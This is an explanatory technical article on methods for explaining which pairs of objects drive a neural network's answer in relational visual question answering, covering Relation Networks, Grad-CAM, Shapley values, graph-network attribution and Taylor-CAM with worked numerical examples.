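# Explaining pairwise relational reasoning in neural networks: which object interactions drive an answer

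## Relational questions, and why a heatmap of single regions cannot explain the answer

In visual question answering, a neural network receives an image and a question about it and returns an answer. Some questions concern a single object, while others are relational, meaning that answering them requires comparing one object with another. When a network gets a relational question right, a researcher may want to know which comparison led to the answer. The common tools for explaining image networks are poorly suited to this because they score each part of the image on its own. A smaller family of methods scores pairs of objects or image regions instead.

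Suppose a 75 by 75 pixel image contains six flat shapes. One is a green square, and the others are an orange circle 13 pixels away from it, a blue square at 25, a yellow circle at 30, a red circle at 39 and a grey square at 50. The questions "What shape is the orange object?" and "What shape is the object closest to the green one?" both have the answer "circle", and both refer to the orange circle. If the orange circle moves to the far corner, the first answer stays the same but the second becomes "square", because the blue square is now the nearest. Moving the green square right next to the grey one has the same effect. The first answer depends only on the orange object, while the second depends on where the green square and the orange circle lie relative to each other and on no other object being nearer to the green square.

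### The two datasets

*A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sort-of-CLEVR, a dataset of images of this kind built to separate relational from non-relational questions. Each of its 10,000 images contains six objects of different colours, so a colour always identifies exactly one object. Each object is a square or a circle, chosen at random. Every image comes with ten non-relational questions, about an object's shape or whether it lies left or right, top or bottom, and ten relational ones. The relational questions are about the shape of the object closest to a given one, the shape of the object furthest from it, or the number of objects with the same shape. Each question is a string of 11 bits rather than English text, with six bits for the colour and five for the type of question, so a wrong answer can't be due to trouble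 with language.

The name refers to CLEVR, an older and harder dataset. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 rendered images of three-dimensional scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. It also has about a million program-generated questions, such as "What color is the thing right of the red sphere?" and "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?" The questions use four spatial relations (left, right, behind, in front), which the program computes from the objects' positions on the ground plane as seen from the camera, and one non-spatial relation, having the same value of some attribute.

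Two features of CLEVR matter for explanations. First, every scene has a scene graph, which lists the objects and their attributes and has an edge for each spatial relation, so the correct answer and the objects it depends on are known exactly. CLEVR-XAI, a later benchmark for explanations, builds on this. Second, Johnson and colleagues removed questions that could be answered without using the relation. For example, if a scene has only one cube, a network could name the colour of "the cube to the right of the sphere" without comparing any objects.

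### A network that computes on pairs

Santoro and colleagues wanted a network whose structure makes comparison easy to learn. Their Relation Network (RN) has the form

RN(O, q) = f( Σᵢ,ⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

where O is a set of items o₁, o₂ and so on, q stands for the question, and f and g are small neural networks. For CLEVR the computation runs as follows.

A convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, first turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. Each cell of this grid is a region. Four layers that each halve the resolution reduce an image of 128 by 128 pixels to a grid of roughly 8 by 8, or 64 regions, each with 24 numbers for its content and a tag for its position. These regions are the oᵢ. Santoro and colleagues call them "objects", and the quotation marks are appropriate because a region can hold a patch of background, half a cube, or parts of two things.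 A second network processes the question word by word and produces the vector q.

Then g takes two regions and q and outputs a vector. It runs with the same weights on every ordered pair of regions, including each region paired with itself, so 64 regions require 4,096 runs per image. The network adds up all 4,096 vectors, which makes the order of the regions irrelevant, and f converts the sum into a logit, or raw score, for each possible answer. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

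Because g takes q as an input, the same two regions can matter for one question and not for another. Because f comes after the sum, it can still combine what different pairs have contributed, which causes problems later.

On CLEVR, the Relation Network reached 95.5% accuracy, against 92.6% for people. A baseline that joined image features to question features, with no step for pairs, reached 52.3%. The best earlier network trained on only images and questions, which used attention to weight regions by their relevance to the question, reached 68.5%. When Santoro and colleagues retrained this attention network from end to end with tuned settings, it reached 76.6%, so better training accounts for about 8 of the 27 points between it and the Relation Network. On questions that compare an attribute of two objects, the retrained version got 75.4% and the Relation Network 97.1%.

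Sort-of-CLEVR gives the cleaner comparison because the convolutional part is the same in both networks. The network with the pair module scored above 94% on both relational and non-relational questions. When an ordinary multi-layer network with more parameters replaced that module, accuracy was just as good on non-relational questions but only 63% on relational ones. On closest and furthest questions it was 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible shapes.

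Some vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, now answer such questions without error in simple scenes. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) found this for five of ten models on left, right, above and below in synthetic 2D scenes, though mistakes remained on photographs. Not every recent model does this well, even on simple scenes. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Ravi Shankar Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2026) measured 61.8% accuracy for the small model Qwen3-VL-4B on relative-position questions about plain 2D shapes.

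### What a heatmap measures

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input contributed to one output of the model. For image networks, the parts are usually pixels or regions, and the scores are usually shown as a coloured overlay called a heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a widely used method of this kind and applied it to image classification and visual question answering.

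Grad-CAM works on the grid of feature vectors from a convolutional layer, normally the last one. Write Aₖ(i, j) for the value of feature k in the region at row i and column j, and y for the logit of the answer in question. The first step is to compute a weight for each feature:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ,ⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The derivative is the rate at which the logit would rise if feature k rose slightly in that region, and the formula averages it over all Z regions. The second step gives every region its heat:

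heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

A region is hot if it is rich in features that raise the answer's logit. Taking the maximum with zero removes regions that lower that logit.

The derivatives in the first step depend on the whole image. If the logit responds to the green square only when the orange circle is near, the weight of the "green" features reflects that. But the resulting map has one number per region and no term for two regions jointly, so it can show the network's use of a pair only as heat on one or both regions.

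### Four numbers

*Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an automated driver that has to stop at a yield sign when a car is passing. Neither the sign nor the car is a reason to stop without the other. The paper proposes Taylor-CAM, which extends Grad-CAM to pairs of regions, but simple arithmetic is enough to work through the example.

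Suppose one network gives a "stop" score of 1 when a sign and a car are both present, and 0 when either or both are missing. A second network adds 0.5 to the score for a sign and 0.5 for a car, regardless of what else is present.

| | Needs both | Adds them up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing present | 0 | 0 |
| Sign alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Car alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sign and car | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to the sign | 0.5 | 0.5 |
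| Credit to the car | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Joint effect beyond the separate ones | 1 | 0 |

The credit in the table is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It averages the rise in the score when an object is added to those already present, over every order of adding the objects. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the general form, in which the credits sum to the score with everything present minus the score with nothing. In the first network, the sign adds 0 if it comes before the car and 1 if it comes after, so it gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does the car. In the second network, the sign adds 0.5 either way. The two networks respond differently to a yield sign on an empty road, but their credits are identical. This happens because the Shapley value splits any effect that inputs produce only together equally among them, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains.

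Grad-CAM has the same problem, although it computes heat differently. Suppose one feature map is 1 at the sign and 0 elsewhere, another is 1 at the car and 0 elsewhere, and the network multiplies the two maps' totals. The derivative with respect to any cell of the sign map is the car map's total, which is 1, so the sign map's weight is 1 and the sign's region gets heat 1. By the same calculation, the car's region also gets heat 1. If the network adds the totals instead of multiplying them, both heats are still 1.

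When there are only two objects and the question is known, a person can often work out the relation from a heatmap that highlights both, but the person is getting the relation from the question, since the map doesn't show it. This no longer works with more objects. Suppose a junction has two signs and two cars, and two networks each score "stop" by multiplying within sign-car pairs and adding the two products. The first pairs each sign with the car in its own lane, and the second pairs each sign with the car in the other lane. With all four objects present, every object has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both networks, so the scores cannot reveal that the second network is dangerously wrong about the road. Six objects have six scores but fifteen pairs, so many different sets of pair effects lead to the same six scores.

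Mixed cases are even harder to spot, because some of the credit does belong to one input alone. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of the function X₁ + 2·X₂·X₃, evaluated where all three inputs are 1 and each has an average of zero. All three get equal credit, even though X₁ acts alone and X₂ and X₃ act only together. Changing either X₂ or X₃ also moves the output twice as far as making the same change to X₁.

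On Sort-of-CLEVR, Lerman and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted the reference object and the objects involved in the answer without showing which was which. For closest-object questions, it would be reasonable to highlight every object, since the network has to compare the distances to all five other objects. The problem was worst for furthest-object questions, because two objects far from the reference object may be next to each other, and a viewer who sees both highlighted can easily think the question is about closeness.

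### Pair relevance, interaction and relation

Scoring pairs can cause a new confusion, because a pair's score could measure any of three different things that often go by the same name.

A relation holds between two objects in the scene. For example, the orange circle is the closest object to the green square whether or not a network processes the image. This remains true when the question is only about the orange object's shape and the green square has no bearing on the answer. CLEVR's scene graphs record relations in this sense, but Santoro and colleagues use "relation" for the output of g, a vector inside the network. The network computes one such vector for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of regions, including pairs of empty background patches.

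Pair relevance is how much a unit of the network that represents a pair contributes to the output. High pair relevance does not show that the network compared the two objects. Suppose the unit for the sign and the car outputs 0.5 for the sign plus 0.5 for the car, and this output is the final score. The unit contributes the whole score, but this is the adding-up network from the table, which compares nothing. A whole Relation Network can also add without comparing. If g(oᵢ, oⱼ) is u(oᵢ) + u(oⱼ) for some function u of a single region, and f passes the sum on unchanged, then the output for n regions is 2n times the sum of all the u(oᵢ), which is a sum over single regions even though the network processed every pair.

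*Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) shows how these terms can be confused. It gives each pair in a Relation Network a learned weight between 0 and 1, and suggests reading the weight as the probability that an edge between the two objects appears in an underlying "reasoning graph". But the weight only multiplies the output of g, so a pair with weight 1 contributes almost nothing if that output is close to zero. Even a large contribution would establish only pair relevance, not that the two objects were related in the scene or in the reasoning.

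An interaction is the part of the joint effect of two inputs that is not the sum of their separate effects. For the sign and the car, it is the score with both, minus the score with the sign alone, minus the score with the car alone, plus the score with neither. As in the last row of the table, that gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the network that needs both and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 for the one that adds them up. Unlike pair relevance, an interaction can be computed even if the network has no unit for the pair. However, we have to choose what input to give the network when the car is "absent", and for a photograph there is no obvious choice.

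Two objects can also interact when their pair relevance is zero. Suppose that in a Relation Network, g outputs 1 for the sign paired with itself, 1 for the car paired with itself, and 0 for the sign paired with the car. Let f subtract 1 from the sum and replace a negative result with 0. The score is then 1 when both objects are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1, as before. This interaction arises in f, after the sum, so ranking the pair units by their contribution would put the sign-car pair last.

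## Reading pairs from networks that compute on pairs

A Relation Network runs g on every ordered pair of regions, so it produces a separate output vector for each pair. The simplest way to explain an answer is to look for the pairs with the largest vectors. An, Lyu and Cho (2018) tried this on Sort-of-CLEVR in *SARN* and found that pairs with little relevance to the question could have high values.

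### The most active pairs

SARN, short for Sequential Attention Relational Network, is an alternative to the Relation Network. It first locates the reference object, such as the green square in a question about what is closest to it. A small network scores each region from its features and the question, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The weighted sum of the regions' feature vectors then represents the reference object, which can therefore cover several grid cells. Next, g runs on each region paired with this vector, so n regions need n runs instead of n².

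An and colleagues compared SARN with a Relation Network and with a baseline in which g takes one region at a time. All three had the same convolutional layers and the same sizes of g and f. The relational questions included two new ones, about the colour of the closest and the furthest object. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Questions | SARN | Relation Network | One region at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
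| Non-relational | 99.84 | 99.81 | 97.58 |
| Relational, all | 94.88 | 89.83 | 83.97 |
| Colour of the furthest object | 93.75 | 84.17 | 67.83 |
| Number of objects with the same shape | 99.67 | 100 | 99.33 |

The last column matters for explanations because the baseline has no unit for any pair, yet it answered 84% of the relational questions and almost all of the counting questions correctly. To count, a network can total the squares and the circles separately, and f can then select the total for the shape the question asks about. A Relation Network could do the same, and its pair vectors would then not show which objects it had compared.

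To see which pairs were active, An and colleagues summed each output vector of g. In SARN's examples, the high totals lay near the blue object when the question asked what was closest to it, and near the red object when the question asked what was furthest from it. The Relation Network's examples looked different. In one, the red and blue objects were furthest apart and the pairs that should have mattered most involved region 23, but the largest total, 9.75, belonged to pairs involving region 0. An and colleagues concluded that they could not confirm from the Relation Network's pairs that its reasoning was sound. They based this on a handful of images and did not report how often it happens.

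### Why activation is not contribution

The 9.75 could also be a value that has no effect on the answer. Suppose g outputs two numbers per pair, (9.75, 0.1) for pair A and (0.5, 2) for pair B, and f returns only the second number of their sum. The totals are 9.85 for A and 2.5 for B, so A ranks first by activation. The logit is 0.1 + 2 = 2.1, so B ranks first by contribution. Totals like those in the SARN examples therefore don't show whether a network relies on irrelevant pairs or relies on the right pairs and has large, unused values for others.

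Derivatives alone show which numbers f uses, but they don't rank the pairs. Because f receives only the sum, the derivative of the logit with respect to g's output is the same for every pair. In the example, it is 0 for the first number and 1 for the second. Multiplying these derivatives by each pair's own output gives the correct contributions, 0.1 for A and 2 for B.

This works because f is simple. Suppose instead that f subtracts 2 from the second number and replaces a negative result with 0. With both pairs present, the logit is 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, and without either one it is 0. Removing either pair therefore lowers the logit by 0.1, and these two contributions add up to twice the logit. Multiplying derivatives by outputs still gives 0.1 and 2, which add up to 21 times the logit. Removal measures how far the logit falls without a pair, while the product measures how much the pair adds to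 the number that f uses. Neither is the pair's share of the logit, because the threshold acts on the two pairs together. In a trained network, f contains many such thresholds.

### Tracing a prediction back to two objects

Baldassarre, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-based Weakly-supervised Learning of Visual Relations with Graph Networks*, scored pairs with derivatives to find triplets such as "person, drive, car" in photographs. The middle term, or predicate, names the relation. They trained the network only on lists of the predicates in each image, such as "push, wear, drive", so the explanation had to recover which objects each predicate applied to.

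The network is a graph neural network, which works on nodes joined by edges. An off-the-shelf detector finds the objects in the image, and each becomes a node with features for its appearance and the shape of its box. An edge joins every ordered pair of objects and carries five numbers: the distance between the two boxes, two numbers for the angle, their overlap and their relative size. A small network turns each edge and its two nodes into one vector, much as g does in a Relation Network. The network then keeps the largest value of each feature across all pairs, whereas a Relation Network sums the vectors. A last layer turns the result into a probability for each predicate.

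After training, the method takes the ten most probable predicates and traces each one back to the input. If yₖ is the probability of predicate k, nᵢ the features of object i and eᵢⱼ the features of the edge from i to j, it computes

rᵢ = ‖∂yₖ/∂nᵢ‖₁ and rᵢⱼ = ‖∂yₖ/∂eᵢⱼ‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives, so a large r means that small changes to those features would change the probability a lot. The pair's score is the product rᵢ · rᵢⱼ · rⱼ. The final ranking also uses the predicate's probability, the detector's confidence in both objects and, optionally, a prior about which kinds of objects go with the predicate. Replacing the derivatives with derivatives times inputs, or using a different norm, made no significant difference on the validation images.

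Baldassarre and colleagues tested the ranking on three datasets with annotated triplets. HICO-DET has about 50,000 images of people using objects, VRD has about 5,000 images with 70 predicates, and UnRel has about 1,000 images of unusual relations. Mean average precision is high when correct triplets rank above incorrect ones, and recall is the share of annotated triplets that appear in the top 50 or 100.

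| Test | No prior | With prior | Best fully supervised method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HICO-DET, mean average precision | 24.25 | 28.04 | 19.40 |
| VRD, recall in top 50, annotated boxes | 27.3 | 43.0 | 52.6 |
| VRD, recall in top 100, annotated boxes | 47.1 | 57.4 | 52.6 |
| VRD, recall in top 50, detected boxes | 5.3 | 10.6 | 15.8 |
| UnRel, mean average precision, detected boxes | 14.9 | 15.1 | 13.4 |

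These are good results for a method that learned without labelled pairs, although they depend on the detector and the predicate classifier as well as on the pair score. On VRD the method fell clearly behind in the top 50, mainly because it does not reliably distinguish subject from object. The label "drive" does not indicate who drives what, and nothing in the training ties the edge from i to j to the reading in which i is the subject, so "person drive car" and "car drive person" can get similar scores. Baldassarre and colleagues often found both in the top 100. The prior for VRD, which is based on how often each category is the subject or the object in a small validation set, doubled recall in the top 50 with detected boxes, but the direction then comes from those counts and not from the explanation.

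The annotations record relations in the scene, so agreement with them shows that the score often finds the right objects, but not that the network compared those objects. If a network's output is the sum of a number for the sign, a number for the car and a number for how close they are, all three derivatives are 1, so the pair's score is 1 even though nothing interacts. If the network instead multiplies the sign's number by the car's number and ignores position, the derivative for the edge is 0, so the score is 0 even though the output depends entirely on the interaction between the two objects.

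Derivatives with respect to edges have also given uneven results on other kinds of graphs. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) used them to pick the top 10% of edges and compared the effect of removing these with that of removing random edges. Three graph-learning methods averaged between 24 and 31, on a scale where 0 means no better than random, and all the others averaged 14 or less. A derivative can be computed for almost any network, but how well it identifies the edges that matter varies widely between networks.

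### Counting which object wins

Some networks for photographs come with their own way of drawing pairs of objects. *MUREL* (Cadene, Ben-younes and colleagues, 2019) introduces a network, MuRel, that updates the feature vector of each of 36 detected objects with information from the others. For objects i and j, it computes a vector rᵢⱼ from their positions and from their appearance combined with the question. For each feature, object i then receives the largest value among all the rᵢⱼ, so that value comes from i's pairing with one object j.

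The pictures come from counting these wins. The object whose vector the pairwise update changed most, relative to the updated vector, appears in green. Any object that won more than 20% of the green object's features appears in red, and if there isn't one, the picture shows no pair. For "What is the man holding?", the network answered "kite", and the picture linked the man's hand to the kite. For a question about a video game, the picture linked the player's hand to the screen.

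Cadene and colleagues judged the links by eye and wrote that they match human intuition. But an object can win many features that the later steps hardly use, just as pair A had a large number that f did not use. The pairwise update also made little difference to accuracy. On VQA 2.0, a large dataset of questions about photographs, the full network scored 65.14%, and a version without the update scored 64.72%. Most of the correct answers evidently did not need the update, so a picture linking a hand and a kite is weak evidence that the answer "kite" came from comparing the two.

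### Attention weights as relations

Attention gives each pair of objects a weight that controls how much information passes from one to the other. Li, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Relation-Aware Graph Attention Network for Visual Question Answering*, used it in a network called ReGAT. Each object i gets a new vector

vᵢ* = σ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W v′ⱼ )

where v′ⱼ joins the features of object j to those of the question, W is a learned matrix, σ is a simple nonlinear function and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The weights for each i sum to 1. In one version of the network, αᵢⱼ depends on how well the features of the two objects match and on their relative position. Since the question is part of v′, the same two objects can get a high weight for one question and a low weight for another.

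Li and colleagues argue that the learned weights can reflect which relations are relevant to a question. They have a good case, because the weights are part of the computation. Reading them requires no separate explanation method, and setting αᵢⱼ to zero would stop object j from affecting object i through that term. Attention also improved accuracy slightly on VQA 2.0, from 63.04% to 63.85% in a version with labelled spatial relations.

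The weight is still only part of the computation. As with the learned pair weights in *Hyperbolic Attention Networks*, we can learn little from it without the vector it multiplies, here W v′ⱼ, and later layers may ignore that vector. ReGAT also runs 16 attention mechanisms in parallel, each with its own weights. It then adds each object's original features back in, so an object can affect the answer without its features passing through any link to another object.

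ReGAT's pictures can make the weights look more informative than they are. Two versions of the network use a graph in which each edge has a label, such as "holding" or "inside". A separate classifier that never receives the question assigns "holding" and similar labels, so an arrow marked "holding" between a man and a bat shows a relation that the classifier found in the scene. The answering network receives the label, but the picture doesn't show whether the answer depended on it. In the version without labels, the pictures show only weights, and the viewer has to supply the relation. Li and colleagues read one high weight, between a person and a traffic light, as "walking".

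Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 over whether attention explains a prediction. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024), Shin, Li and colleagues suggest that part of the problem, at least in graph networks, comes from averaging the weights over layers. In their example, a two-layer network computes an output for node 27. The edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.575. But the first layer affects the output only through the second, where node 27's own earlier vector has a weight of 0.25. The edge therefore contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 through the first layer and 0.25 through the second, for a total of 0.475.

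The error can be much larger for distant edges. Information from node 70 reaches node 27 only by going to node 40 in the first layer and on to node 27 in the second, so the second-layer weight of the edge from 70 to 40 has no effect on node 27. If that edge had a weight of 0.9 in both layers, its average would be 0.9, but its corrected score would be 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

On synthetic and real graphs, Shin and colleagues found that the corrected scores were more faithful than the averages and closer to known explanations. This is good evidence against plain averaging but weaker evidence that attention shows relations in images, because the corrected scores still leave out the vectors that the weights multiply. Changing the weights inside a network and seeing how the answer changes is a more direct test, and researchers have begun to apply it to vision-language models.

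### Following information through several layers

The correction multiplies weights along a path. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) also scores paths, which it calls walks, but uses the vectors as well as the weights. A walk lists one node for the input and one for each layer above it. In a two-layer network, "hand, kite, kite" is the walk in which information from the hand reaches the kite in the first layer and stays there in the second.

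Their method, GNN-LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the nodes of the top layer. It then divides one node's share among the nodes that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied, and continues down to the input. Suppose the kite's share is 2, and the hand supplied three quarters of what the kite received while the kite's own earlier vector supplied the rest. The walk from the hand gets 1.5 and the walk that stays at the kite gets 0.5. Unlike a heatmap, the walks also show where the information from the hand went.

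Schnake and colleagues derive the method from a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives. The network uses the graph's edges again at every layer, so its output contains products of edges, which first derivatives can't separate. A simpler version of the method multiplies derivatives by edge values layer by layer. Its scores add up exactly to the output if the network's layers are piecewise linear and have no constant terms. With a constant such as the 2 that f subtracted earlier, the scores no longer add up exactly. GNN-LRP uses more robust rules for dividing the shares, which usually lose less of the output.

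Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest, and in a second test by removing nodes in the order that should change it least. One of the networks was VGG-16, an image classifier that they treated as a graph of neighbouring image positions. On the first test, GNN-LRP scored 14.04, against 13.18 for a similar method that scores single nodes and 7.90 for a random order. On the second test, where lower is better, the three scores were 6.05, 6.67 and 11.47. Scoring walks instead of single positions thus gave a small improvement on both tests for this network. On sentiment analysis, GNNExplainer, which searches for a set of important edges, did slightly better than GNN-LRP on the first test, with 20.23 against 20.05.

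Walks can reveal where a network combines two objects, as in a photograph of an arm holding a dumbbell. VGG-16 labels the photograph "dumbbell", and earlier work had shown that it uses the arm as well. In the third and fourth blocks of layers, the walks from the arm and from the dumbbell stay separate. In the fifth, both converge on a point near the wrist. Schnake and colleagues interpret this convergence as the network composing a single "dumbbell-arm" concept.

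That interpretation goes beyond the scores. The products in the Taylor expansion are products of edges, not of the contents of two objects. If a network only adds up what arrives at each node, the walks from the arm to the wrist and from the dumbbell to the wrist both have high scores, yet the arm and the dumbbell do not interact. The convergence of the walks shows where the network brings the two together, but further tests are needed to determine whether one changes the effect of the other.

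Explaining an answer through walks also takes a lot of computation, because a full explanation needs a separate pass through the network for each walk. If 36 objects all connect to each other, a network with three layers has 36⁴ = 1,679,616 walks. For VGG-16, Schnake and colleagues kept only the start and end of each walk within a block and processed many walks at once, which cut the work to about 49 passes per block. Later methods avoid listing the walks. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong et al., 2022) adds up the scores of all the walks inside a chosen part of the graph. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* finds the highest-scoring walks in polynomial instead of exponential time, although the search is only approximate at the level of whole nodes.

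### Subgraphs, and which ones people prefer

A network can also select a small part of the graph while it computes the answer. *Intrinsic Subgraph Generation for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (Tilli and Vu, 2024) describes such a network for GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. The network receives the annotated scene graph instead of the image. In its last layer, it scores every node against the question, keeps the top 15% and sets the rest to zero. It then computes the answer from the question and the remaining nodes.

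With the restriction, the network scored 94.79%, about the same as the 94.78% of an earlier graph attention network without it. Accuracy fell to 77.88% when only 10% of the nodes remained. The first three layers pass information between all the nodes, so by the time the network discards a node, the neighbours it keeps may already hold that node's information. The answer can therefore depend on nodes outside the selected subgraph. The subgraph also doesn't rank the pairs inside it.

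Tilli and Vu also had 16 people make 288 comparisons between explanations. Each time, the participant saw a question, a scene graph and two subgraphs from different methods, and chose the better subgraph or called them equally good or equally bad. Tilli and Vu used a statistical model to turn the choices into preference scores: 0.52 for the built-in subgraphs, 0.35 for GNNExplainer, 0.09 for Integrated Gradients (a method based on derivatives) and 0.04 for random nodes. Under this model, people would prefer the built-in subgraph to GNNExplainer's about 60% of the time.

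The advantage did not extend to the questions that depend most on pairs. The built-in subgraphs scored 0.38 on questions about relations, against 0.39 for GNNExplainer, and 0.33 on questions that compare objects, against 0.41. With so few comparisons per question type, these differences could easily be due to chance.

People's preferences closely followed how many of the objects named in the question appeared in the subgraph, with a correlation of 0.99 across the four methods. Four methods are too few to give that correlation much weight, but it is consistent with people choosing the explanation that looks right to them. The order was different when Tilli and Vu replaced the features of the selected nodes with random values and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell to 37.13% for the built-in subgraphs and to 33.28% for both GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients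 was not limited to 15% of the nodes, which may account for its large effect. GNNExplainer had the same limit as the built-in method, and the nodes it chose affected accuracy slightly more, even though people liked its explanations less.

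## Finding pairs with second derivatives

Second derivatives measure how much one input to a network changes the effect of another. Taylor-CAM uses them to extend Grad-CAM to pairs of regions, and Integrated Hessians and H-Sets are also based on them. The main obstacle for all three methods is that many image networks have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

### The cross derivative

If the derivative of an output F with respect to an input x₁ depends on another input x₂, the two inputs interact. The cross derivative, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how fast the first derivative changes as x₂ rises. Lerman and colleagues use it as their definition of an interaction, following Ai and Norton's *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (2003). Their example is

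F = x₁·sin(x₂) + cos(x₃)

The derivative with respect to x₁ is sin(x₂), and differentiating this with respect to x₂ gives cos(x₂). This is nonzero for most values of x₂, so x₁ and x₂ interact. The derivative with respect to x₃ is −sin(x₃), which contains neither x₁ nor x₂. Both cross derivatives with x₃ are therefore zero, so x₃ does not interact with x₁ or x₂.

A cross derivative describes only one point, so it can differ from the interaction measured by removing inputs. Let 0 stand for an absent input, and let the present values be x₁ = 1 and x₂ = π/2. The term cos(x₃) cancels out. The rest of F is 1 with both inputs and 0 with one or neither, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. But the cross derivative with both inputs present is cos(π/2) = 0. Integrating the cross derivative over x₁ and x₂ from 0 to their present values recovers the 1.

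Averaging over several inputs reduces the chance of missing an interaction because of one unlucky point. T-NID, a method by Lerman and colleagues for tables of numbers, averages over four examples: those closest to the mean, the minimum and the mode of the data, and a random one. They tested it on ten synthetic functions with known interactions, using a score that is 1 if every interacting pair ranks above every non-interacting pair and about 0.5 for a random ranking. T-NID averaged 0.975. NID, which reads interactions from the network's weights, averaged 0.92, and GLIDER, another method that uses cross derivatives, averaged 0.892. These results show that cross derivatives can find interactions in a trained network, at least when the network is small and smooth and each input is a single number.

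### From Grad-CAM to Taylor-CAM

A region of an image has a whole vector of features, so two regions have many cross derivatives between them. Taylor-CAM combines these into one score. Write xᵢₚ for feature p of region i, and F for the part of the network that comes after the convolutional layers. The starting point is the region's importance according to Grad-CAM:

Iᵢ = Σₚ xᵢₚ Σₖ ∂F/∂xₖₚ

The inner sum runs over all regions k. This is the heat formula from before, except that it adds up the derivatives instead of averaging them and keeps negative results.

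Lerman and colleagues then consider how much changing region j would change the importance of region i. In their example, replacing the passing car with an empty road changes what the yield sign means for the driver. To measure this, they differentiate Iᵢ with respect to every feature m of region j and add up the results:

Sᵢⱼ = Σₘ ∂Iᵢ/∂xⱼₘ = Σₘ Σₚ xᵢₚ Σₖ ∂²F/∂xₖₚ∂xⱼₘ

The factor xᵢₚ stays the same because changing region j does not affect the features of region i. Finally, they square Sᵢⱼ so that a fall in importance counts as much as a rise. To score three regions, they differentiate Sᵢⱼ again with respect to the third region's features, and they can repeat this for any number of regions. They call the version for pairs Hessian-CAM, after the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of a function, and they call the whole series Taylor-CAM.

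In their tests, a simpler formula did as well and often better. It keeps only the term with k = i:

Sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₚ xᵢₚ ∂²F/∂xᵢₚ∂xⱼₘ

Lerman and colleagues suggest that the derivatives in region i may match its own features more precisely. A small example shows another advantage of using only k = i. Suppose three regions have one feature each, with values 1, 1 and 5, and F = x₁·x₂, so region 3 has no effect on F. The full formula still gives regions 3 and 2 a score of 5·(∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂) = 5, because the sum over k includes the interaction between regions 1 and 2. Regions 1 and 2 themselves score only 1. With k = i, the score of regions 3 and 2 is 0.

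The simpler formula also distinguishes the two networks that Grad-CAM could not tell apart. One multiplies the total of a "sign" map by the total of a "car" map, and the other adds the totals. In the adding network, all second derivatives are zero, so every pair scores 0. In the multiplying network, the pair made up of the sign's region and the car's region scores 1.

But the sign's region also scores 1 with every empty region, because a car appearing there would change the sign's importance too. The reverse score distinguishes the car from an empty region, because the car's region scores 1 with the sign's region, while an empty region has no features and scores 0. Adding the scores from both orders gives 2 for the sign and the car, and 1 for the sign and an empty region. Lerman and colleagues also add the two scores, though they say this is only to make the presentation clearer.

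They also write that the order can be informative, since the meaning of the yield sign may depend on the car but not the other way round. Cross derivatives can't show this, because differentiating by the sign first and the car second gives the same result as the reverse order. In the simpler formula, Sᵢⱼ and Sⱼᵢ contain the same cross derivatives and differ only in which region's features multiply them. With one feature per region, the region with the larger value gets the larger score.

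The sum over m can be 0 even when two regions interact. Suppose the car's region has two features, "car" and "empty road", and F = sign·(car − road). The sign's importance rises with the first feature at a rate of 1 and falls with the second at the same rate, so the sum and its square are both 0. However, replacing the car with an empty road lowers the first feature and raises the second, which changes the sign's importance by 2. The reverse score is still 1 here, but if both regions have opposed features like these, both scores can be 0.

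Lerman and colleagues describe another case where the method may miss the pair that the network relied on. Suppose the question is "What is the color of the circle furthest from the pink square?" and the two furthest circles are both blue. Turning the furthest circle into a square doesn't change the answer.

Taylor-CAM needs only modest computation for a Relation Network. The code that Lerman and colleagues used turns each image into a 5 by 5 grid with 24 features per region, or 600 numbers, which have 360,000 second derivatives. Taylor-CAM differentiates the importance of one region at a time instead of computing each second derivative separately. Each pass gives that region's scores with all the others, so 25 passes cover every pair. Scoring groups of three regions takes one pass for each ordered pair, or about 600 passes. Lerman and colleagues report that no explanation took more than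 a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

### Networks made of straight pieces

The most common activation function in image networks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network made only of linear layers and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear. Within each piece, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so all the second derivatives are zero. On the borders between pieces, the slope jumps, so the second derivative doesn't exist.

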